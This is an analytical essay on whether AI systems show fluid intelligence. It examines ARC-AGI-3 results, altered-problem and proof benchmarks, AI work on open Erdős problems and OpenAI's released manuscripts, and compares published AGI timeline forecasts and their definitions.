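This explanation has to fit with the poor scores of models that don't reason at run time. If training on similar puzzles had stored ready-made answers, those models might have done well too. More plausibly, training taught the reasoning models routines for such puzzles, which they still have to write out step by step. In its paper, the foundation similarly says that reasoning models in general depend on training in particular kinds of reasoning, whereas earlier models depended on training in particular tasks.

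Small specialised programs provide further evidence about what the puzzles require. *Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition. Her network has only 7 million weights but scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Another entry, CompressARC, had no pretraining. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network lacks both the broad knowledge of a language model and the ability to learn a wide range of skills, so a substantial score on ARC-AGI-1 can't require either.

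These programs do not show that general models solve the puzzles in the same narrow way, just as a chess program does not show that a human grandmaster lacks intelligence. Their developers designed them for ARC and built their own understanding of the puzzles into them. Chollet made the same objection to the ANALOGY program of the 1960s. A solver without pretraining is an odd case under his definition, because it starts with very little knowledge and learns each puzzle from a handful of examples. Ignoring the knowledge that went into its design, it might count as a more efficient learner than a large language model with a higher score.

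Simple methods also made some progress on ARC-AGI-3. In a trial competition in summer 2025, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture won with 12.58 per cent. The second-placed program built a map of the states it had visited. Both explored widely to find a winning combination of actions. Their scores are for three hidden trial games, so they are not directly comparable with the official results, but a system evidently doesn't need to understand a game's rules to score around 10 per cent. The same conclusion doesn't apply to Astra's score on the adapter, because undirected exploration uses far more actions than a person needs.

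The foundation tried to make training on similar tasks less useful for ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games and only 25 public ones. The private games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public set. The foundation also says it wants to discount systems trained on large numbers of imitation games. But it tests commercial models over the internet and can't inspect their training data. The semi-private games also pass through the companies' servers during each test, which the foundation treats as a small risk of leakage. The results therefore can't show how much of Astra's improvement over Sol came from practice on similar games and how much from a more general ability to learn.

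### How Astra played

The foundation reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This figure must refer to the Provider Adapter, because Astra scored only 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. A model that beat the baseline on 96 per cent of levels would score above 90 per cent even if it failed all the others.

This kind of efficiency is hard to achieve by trial and error. Apart from the easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A system that matches people on almost every later level has to draw the right conclusions from a few observations, at least about what matters for winning.

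The foundation also reports that, while playing, Astra wrote compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games that expressed their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In the game with the symbols and the door, such a model might include two rules: the tile turns the symbol by 90 degrees, and the door opens when the symbols match. A player who knows these rules can calculate how many times to visit the tile instead of experimenting.

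This bears on the third definition, which concerns the process behind a skill. The rules of a new private game are not in any text the model could have copied, so Astra must have worked them out during play. It may not have originated the method it used, because programmers write down rules, track the state of a system and plan ahead, and a language model learns about these practices from a great deal of text and code. In Tsvi's terms, Astra produced new knowledge of each game, possibly using a general skill that it had copied or acquired through reinforcement learning. People also learn games partly with acquired methods, so this alone does not separate Astra from a human player.

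The notes are also imperfect evidence of what caused the moves, since a network can write down a correct rule but choose its actions in some other way. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether the moves change to match. They have done similar experiments on small networks, swapping internal symbols instead of editing written notes.

Astra costs much more per game than human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games each. That is $13 to $21 per attempt, excluding the cost of the test centre. The official score depends only on moves, so the difference doesn't affect it. But it would matter to an employer and would lower Astra's rating under Yudkowsky's ratio of results to resources.

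A good test of intelligence should also predict success elsewhere, and the early evidence on this is mixed. Astra scored 61 at launch on an index of general tests by the company Artificial Analysis, cited by TNW. That was the same score as the model it replaced, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness was eight times as high as Sol's. ARC-AGI-3 may measure an ability separate from the knowledge and skill that most benchmarks test, or Astra may equally have improved at something narrow. Two models are far too few to decide between these explanations, and Artificial Analysis replaced that version of its index the day after the launch.

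### What the score means for the concept

OpenAI said at the launch that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, and according to TNW, OpenAI announced an era of AGI based on the result. In a statement included in the launch post, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in both its ability to solve novel environments and how efficiently it learns to do so. He said it had effectively matched people on this benchmark.

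The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is consistent with Astra's parity on the games, because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success at 55 games demonstrates that ability only for those games, although failure to learn even one simple game would show that a system lacks it. Chollet had taken the same position after o3's result in 2024, when he said ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

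That paper, which argues that o3 is not AGI, objects to the puzzles' narrow form. Each puzzle has a single correct solution, and the test-taker always has to find the simplest rule that produces it. Few problems outside a test are like this. The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where many sequences of moves can win and the player also has to discover the goal. But its games are still simplified worlds with only a few controls, where nothing happens until the player acts and a level clearly ends when it is won.

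This last feature is important for interpreting Astra's success. The foundation argued in a spring 2026 paper that models reason well only in domains that their training covers thoroughly and where a program can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. Astra's mastery, within months, of games it had never seen doesn't necessarily refute this, because games with clear winning conditions are themselves a domain in which a program can check success, and developers can generate them in unlimited numbers. Only OpenAI can say whether it trained Astra on many such games. If it did, the result fits the foundation's account; if not, the account is probably wrong.

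The foundation's changing account of what its tests measure is another problem for the concept of fluid intelligence. It says that ARC-AGI measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which moves as AI improves. In 2025 it presented ARC-AGI-2 as a test of "higher levels of fluid intelligence". Now that models have mastered that version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to interactive environments. This may be a reasonable refinement, since learning from supplied examples and learning by exploring are different tasks. But forecasters can't define fluid intelligence as whatever the newest ARC-AGI test measures, because they would have to revise their date for human-level fluid intelligence with each new version, even if neither the AI systems nor their expectations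 had changed.

A fixed version avoids this, but gives a much more limited result. AI systems reached human-level fluid intelligence in September 2026 if that means matching the typical successful player's number of moves on ARC-AGI-3, with memory between moves and no adjustment for prior training. If the definition does adjust for prior training, results on the same games don't settle whether AI systems have reached it.

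## Evidence from unfamiliar problems outside ARC-AGI

If AI systems have a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they should show it on tests other than ARC-AGI. To some extent they do. On text versions of classic psychological tests, the best models match or exceed people, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades. AI systems did worse with images, difficult formal proofs and open-ended research. The mathematical results are the best evidence that models do more than copy finished answers, but stored methods and large-scale search could still explain much of the success.

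### Changing a problem's content

Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by keeping a problem's structure and replacing its familiar content. Suppose "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the test-taker has to change "i j k" in the same way. The answer is "i j l", because the last letter moves forward by one. In the altered version, the test-taker is first told that the alphabet is now m, d, t, b, w, h, r, k. If "m d t" changes to "m d b", then "b w h" should change to "b w r". A model that answers "b w i" has used the ordinary alphabet instead.

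A lower score on the altered version suggests that the model relied on familiar content. But the altered puzzle also requires the model to use a new letter order, so the researcher has to check separately that it can identify which letter follows h in that order. Researchers ran studies of this kind in 2023 and 2024, and Haznitrama and colleagues cite work in which language models failed at simple patterns in modified alphabets. Developers have since replaced those models, so the studies now matter mostly for their method.

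*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) introduces DRE-Bench, which varies the quantities in a problem instead of its symbols. It has 36 grid tasks, each with a program that generates variants of one rule. In one task, an object moves to the right by a distance that the program sets anywhere from 1 to 30. A model that has understood the rule should handle a distance of 25 as well as a distance of 2. The tasks cover four levels: attributes such as size, spatial changes such as rotation, sequential tasks such as sorting, and physical concepts such as gravity.

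The 11 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and an answer counted only if the whole grid was right. Accuracy fell with each level, and every model failed on the physical concepts. Reasoning before answering helped, with QwQ-32B averaging over 20 points more than Qwen2.5-32B, which answers directly. Claude 3.7, the best of the models that answered directly, got about 59 per cent on attributes, 58 per cent on spatial changes and 54 per cent on planning, but only 2.5 per cent on sorting. Sorting is a routine operation in programming, so Claude probably had trouble recognising or drawing it in a grid of digits.

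Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model whose accuracy declines as the variants get more complex may lack genuine fluid intelligence. But a model can know a rule and still apply it unreliably. If it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, it will complete 95 per cent of five-step problems and only 74 per cent of 30-step ones. The top level of DRE-Bench also requires some physics, which is crystallised knowledge. The benchmark is not very independent of ARC-AGI, because it uses the same kind of grid and ARC Prize's prompt. Training on ARC-style puzzles could raise scores on both.

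### Proofs without subject matter

ProofGrid is a set of proof tests that use abstract problems with no subject matter. For example, one can conclude "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C" without knowing what the letters stand for. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 15 such tasks, which involved writing proofs, checking them or filling in missing steps. The prompt explains the notation, and a program checks the result. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that such problems require fluid intelligence because there is no subject knowledge to draw on.

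Three models that do about equally well on a familiar set of mathematics problems differ greatly on one of the simpler proof-writing tasks:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek 3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 87.6% | 91.5% | 91% |
| Proof writing | 35% | 49% | 94% |

The contrast arises partly because models near the top of an easy test can't differ by much. OpenAI's o4-mini is a better example. It solved about 22 per cent of the competition subset of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the average team of human mathematicians solved about 19 per cent. But on ProofGrid it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models. On one of the harder writing tasks it scored 6 per cent, while o3, a related model, scored 22 per cent.

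These results show that skill at mathematics problems with a numerical answer doesn't guarantee skill at formal proof, but not that formal proof is a purer measure of fluid intelligence. Most of the tasks use natural deduction, a method of proof that universities teach and that a model can learn from textbooks and practice on proofs that a computer can check. Hebb counted such methods, along with facts, among the things people acquire.

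Failure on these tasks is also hard to interpret. Models often wrote proofs with an invalid step and then rejected the same step when shown it in isolation. They could evidently spot the mistake but did not do so consistently over a long argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often planned a proof well even when they made errors in carrying it out.

To rule out reliance on a practised method, researchers would have to make the method new as well as the content. They could invent a proof system with rules unlike those in any textbook, explain it on one page and test models whose training ended before anyone published it. The test would work best for comparing models with similar training.

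### The same test in words and pictures

The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted in 2026 include a search for hidden tokens. The player opens boxes one at a time until a token turns up, and the token then moves to a box that has not yet held it. The score is

*S* = (tokens found / total tokens) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

where an error is a choice that the player could have avoided, such as reopening a box already known to be empty. A player who finds all eight tokens but makes 4 errors in 40 guesses scores 0.9.

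Ten models and 11 people received a full record of their earlier moves, and the people averaged 0.98. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble using information they already have. But the text removed almost all of GPT-5's errors without adding any information about the state of the game, so a simpler explanation for GPT-5 is that it misread the image.

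Scores also varied between identical runs. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look much better or worse than its average.

On the text versions of the token search, matrix puzzles and card sorting, the best models matched or exceeded people. The human samples were very small, and the models may have read detailed descriptions of these tests, which psychologists have used for decades. But if a model can solve the same kind of problem in words, its failure on the image version is weak evidence that it reasons poorly.

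On text-based matrix puzzles with multiple-choice answers, the models that the researchers could test with and without reasoning did better without it. Long chains of thought seemed to make the models more easily misled by the wrong options. If fluid intelligence is the improvement a model gets from run-time reasoning, these models' fluid intelligence on this test would be negative.

### Learning during use

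The card-sorting test measures how quickly a player learns from feedback. In the easy version, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one counts, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each completed rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so a player who needs eight guesses gets 0.625. An unfinished rule scores zero.

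People averaged 0.78 across the versions of the test, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves. If every rule took equally long, these scores would correspond to about 6.4 and 6.0 guesses per rule. Models did better on this test than on the other two, and more of them reached the human range. With a few simple rules to choose from, some models therefore need about as few examples as people do.

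The gain did not always last. On the image version, the weaker models made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had already excluded, although they had access to the whole record. A critic can also point out that choosing among three or four obvious rules is much easier than discovering one, and that a model may have learned in training that the rule in this test changes without notice. A version with unpublished rules and an unannounced schedule of changes would remove that advantage.

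On DRE-Bench, giving models additional worked examples of a rule raised their accuracy only slightly. They may have learned most of what they could from the first few, or they may have found the rule but had trouble applying it.

Learning that lasts from one session to the next is a separate matter. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same open mathematical problem. One successful attempt cost $405 and took 27 hours. Another cost $1,384, took 84 hours, and arrived at what appears to be essentially the same argument. A mathematician who had solved the problem once would not have needed to start again from the beginning. The repetition was partly a result of the experiment, which ran each attempt in an isolated environment, but without notes the model could not have kept the result anyway.

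Notes can preserve a solution, but learning efficiency also requires better performance on new problems. Suppose a model plays 50 unfamiliar games, writes notes, and then needs 20 moves on each new game, while a fresh copy of the model needs 40. If the new games belong to different families from the old ones, the model can't have looked up their solutions in its notes. Testing it again a week later, with and without its notes, would show whether the gain lasted and whether it depended on the notes. People could take the same test with their own notes.

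### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed these as open only because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but it was not evidence of originality.

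Bloom and Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026 and designed it to exclude that kind of mistake. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

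Astra solved 2 of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to 5. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member, *N*, can be in a set of *n* numbers. He conjectured that there is some constant *c* above zero for which

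*N* ≥ *c* · 2^*n*

always holds. Powers of two give *N* = 0.5 · 2^*n*, and mathematicians had found sets that bring the factor down to about 0.22. Astra proved that suitable sets can bring it as close to zero as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when Bloom chose them, so Astra cannot have copied a complete one. It could still have combined known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. They say many Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom selected these 68 partly to avoid such cases, and he expects most solutions to contain important new ideas. Mathematicians have only begun to study whether Astra's solutions do.

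A critic could also attribute the results to large-scale search. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, using what look like three different arguments. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10 chance of success, all six would succeed only once in a million times, so luck is a poor explanation for that problem. But the attempts took between 5 and 19 hours, which leaves plenty of time for systematic search within each one. Astra solved two other problems in only one of three attempts each, which fits better with a search that only sometimes finds the right path.

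The score of 2 out of 68 may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model has to translate its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 9 per cent of the problems therefore led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of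 the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

Checking has only begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

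About 42 per cent of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. This guarantees that the formal statement is true but not that it matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

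In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

Bloom's list provides a partial check on the release, since OpenAI did not choose the problems on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's manuscripts. If those solutions are correct, the unreleased model can solve important problems that an outsider picked in advance. But OpenAI's procedure differed from the one used in the $300 test, so its results can't be compared directly with Astra's score.

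The manuscripts also give some evidence of how much search was involved. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 and infer that OpenAI did not use the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, the total computing time per result would be about 11 times as long, or some 32 hours, which is still far from an exhaustive search. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by testing many candidates. Testing cases one by one can't prove a general claim about infinitely many cases, although a system can also search through possible arguments.

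In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the papers contain "clever new ideas" that human mathematicians have yet to understand. If he is right, copying can't fully explain these results. But he wrote within days of the release, and showing that an idea is new requires comparing it in detail with earlier work.

Researchers would need complete records of the model's attempts, including the failures, to rule out stored techniques and extensive search as explanations more convincingly. These records would show how many approaches it tried, where the decisive step came from and which kinds of problem it couldn't solve. OpenAI has published prompts and shortened summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. Sutherland has called on it to publish the unsolved problems too.

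### Finding questions and judging answers

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, which is the harder part of much research. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's model may also find problems itself, because some of its questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

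The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests originality differently, using ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but never published. Expert referees judged the AI systems' proofs for novelty as well as correctness, and seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. Because the problems were unpublished, a model couldn't find the solutions in its training data, and because people had already solved them, a failure can't mean that a problem is too hard for anyone to solve.

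In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to AI research. Agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often such work would fail, but they suggest that a system can do the technical work of a research project without producing something that experts in the subject accept.

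That difference may matter when judging the mathematical successes. Lean gives a model reliable feedback on its proofs, but open-ended research has no comparable checker. A critic can therefore attribute the successes to training and search in a field well suited to both. If models did similarly well on unpublished questions in several fields, with experts judging the results blind, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

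These studies cannot show whether tests of altered problems, learning during use and original research rank models similarly, because they mostly tested different models. None of the five models in the Erdős comparison was tested on DRE-Bench or the neuropsychological tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were given both the neuropsychological and the proof tests, but two models are too few to compare rankings. In the Erdős comparison, Astra came first and the other four models tied at zero. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but a newer model from the same company would probably do better on almost any difficult test. A useful comparison would give all three kinds of test to a dozen or more models of similar age and size, and check whether the rankings still agreed after accounting for each model's general level of performance.

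## What published timelines require, and how their dates differ

Published dates for AGI range from late 2026 to 2116. Most forecasters define AGI by the work that AI systems can do. A few imply that it requires something like fluid intelligence, and one question on the forecasting site Metaculus limits how much practice a system may have. The dates also differ because the forecasters answered in different years and on different assumptions, and in one survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date by 69 years. The gap between the early and late dates is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long fluid intelligence will take to develop.

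### What each forecast defines

A system could meet a definition based only on outcomes by using learned skill in place of fluid intelligence. Other definitions implicitly require fluid intelligence by listing achievements that learned skill alone seems unlikely to produce. A few explicitly require it, or something close to it, by setting a condition on how the system learns or reasons.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them when AI would be able to do any task a person can do, and when it would be able to do any occupation. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A later AI Impacts survey put the date for tasks at 2042. An AI that can do "any task" has to cope with unfamiliar ones, but neither question restricts how the AI does the work or how much practice it gets.

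The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a similar outcome, an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

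The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

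Shane Legg, who proposed the universal intelligence measure with Marcus Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, separates "minimal" from "full" AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after the minimal kind. He proposes testing a system on all the typical tasks, then giving teams months to search for weak points with full access to how it works. The testers could invent problems nobody has written about, so the test implies a need for fluid intelligence, even though the definition does not mention it.

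Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a January 2026 interview in which he said AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can." He said an AGI should be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or a theory like general relativity, and that solving a conjecture was not enough. He also required physical skill comparable to athletes', and thought all this was five to ten years away.

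Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expresses scepticism about that date and quotes the definition, which requires intellectual capabilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Nobel Prizes reward original work, so the definition also implies an ability to go beyond known solutions.

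Metaculus, where members of the public make forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general" and "first general" AI. A weakly general system must pass a basic test of human-like conversation and a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the "first general" question, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, assemble a complex model car, answer questions in many subjects at expert level, and solve job-interview programming problems. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one.

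| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Central date or probability | Learning or reasoning ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI can do any task a person can | 50% by 2047 | Outcome only |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI can do any occupation | 50% by 2116 | Outcome only |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Matches Nobel winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Implied |
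| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI: does most people's typical cognitive tasks | 50% by 2028 | Implied |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive capabilities, plus physical skill | 5 to 10 years | Implied |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Outcome only |
| Metaculus, weakly general | July 2026 | Passes four tests, one with a limit on practice | August 2028 | Named |
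| Metaculus, first general | July 2026 | Passes tests of conversation, robotics, knowledge and programming | October 2032 | Outcome only |
| AI Futures Project, SAR | November 2026 | Replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Outcome only |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Outcome only |

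The outcome definitions have both the latest date in the table and some of the earliest, while the forecasts that imply or name an ability all fall between late 2026 and 2036. This is not the pattern we would expect if a fluid-intelligence requirement delayed the dates, because the outcome definitions should then have the earliest ones.

Some definitions of AGI are much stricter about learning than any of these. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason better. A model pretrained on much of the internet would fail this standard however well it performed. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI explicitly requires on-the-spot reasoning, but it gives a way to score systems rather than a date.

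### Who answered, and on what conditions

People disagree about dates even when they agree on what the AI must be able to do. Zvi Mowshowitz read the AI Futures Project's November update and the main evidence behind it, and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The update's writers, using the same definition of a SAR, all considered it likely.

The groups also consist of different kinds of people. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers, many of whom may have spent only a few minutes on these questions. The AI Futures Project has a handful of full-time forecasters, some of whom have predicted fast progress for years. Company leaders know about unreleased models but have a commercial interest in what the public expects.

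Conditions can shift a median by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median answer was an 80 per cent chance that, before then, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median would be later. (This is approximate, because medians of many people's answers do not multiply exactly.)

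The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament shows how large this effect can be. Superforecasters gave AGI a 21 per cent chance by 2050, 50 per cent by 2081 and 75 per cent by 2100. If one counts only the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, the median is the year when the overall probability reaches half of 75 per cent, or 37.5 per cent. On a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2081, that happens in about 2068. The condition alone therefore brings the median forward by about 13 years.

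The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, but also gives a 30 per cent chance to a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027. The overall probability of arrival in 2027 is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, so it is no longer more likely than not. The assumption matters more than usual here because Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post.

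### How fast the dates move

The same person can also give very different dates a few months apart. In December 2025 Hassabis still thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Unless he relaxed his definition, he brought the date forward by at least two years. Yet in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers needed to solve.

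Legg has not changed his date. In March 2024 he already gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, defining it as a system that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can do, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). He thought then that models answered spontaneously and still had to learn to plan, criticise their plans and revise them. He expected them to improve in this way soon, which may explain why he kept his date after companies released models that reason at length. In September 2026 he said he was still comfortable with the forecast, now for "minimal" AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

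The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts most abruptly. In mid-August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at the time gave a SAR a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, with the definition of a SAR unchanged, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027. Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027.

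Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. One basis for this was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

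METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called that number very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

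They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
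| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its dates became later. Most of the methods use data from the same company over the same short period, so they are less independent than you might assume from the number of rows.

Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, is the part of this forecast closest to fluid intelligence, because it includes choosing well among experiments that nobody has tried. But people also acquire taste by seeing many projects succeed and fail, so it may be largely crystallised. The forecast doesn't depend on which it is, because it assumes only that taste will keep improving at roughly its recent rate.

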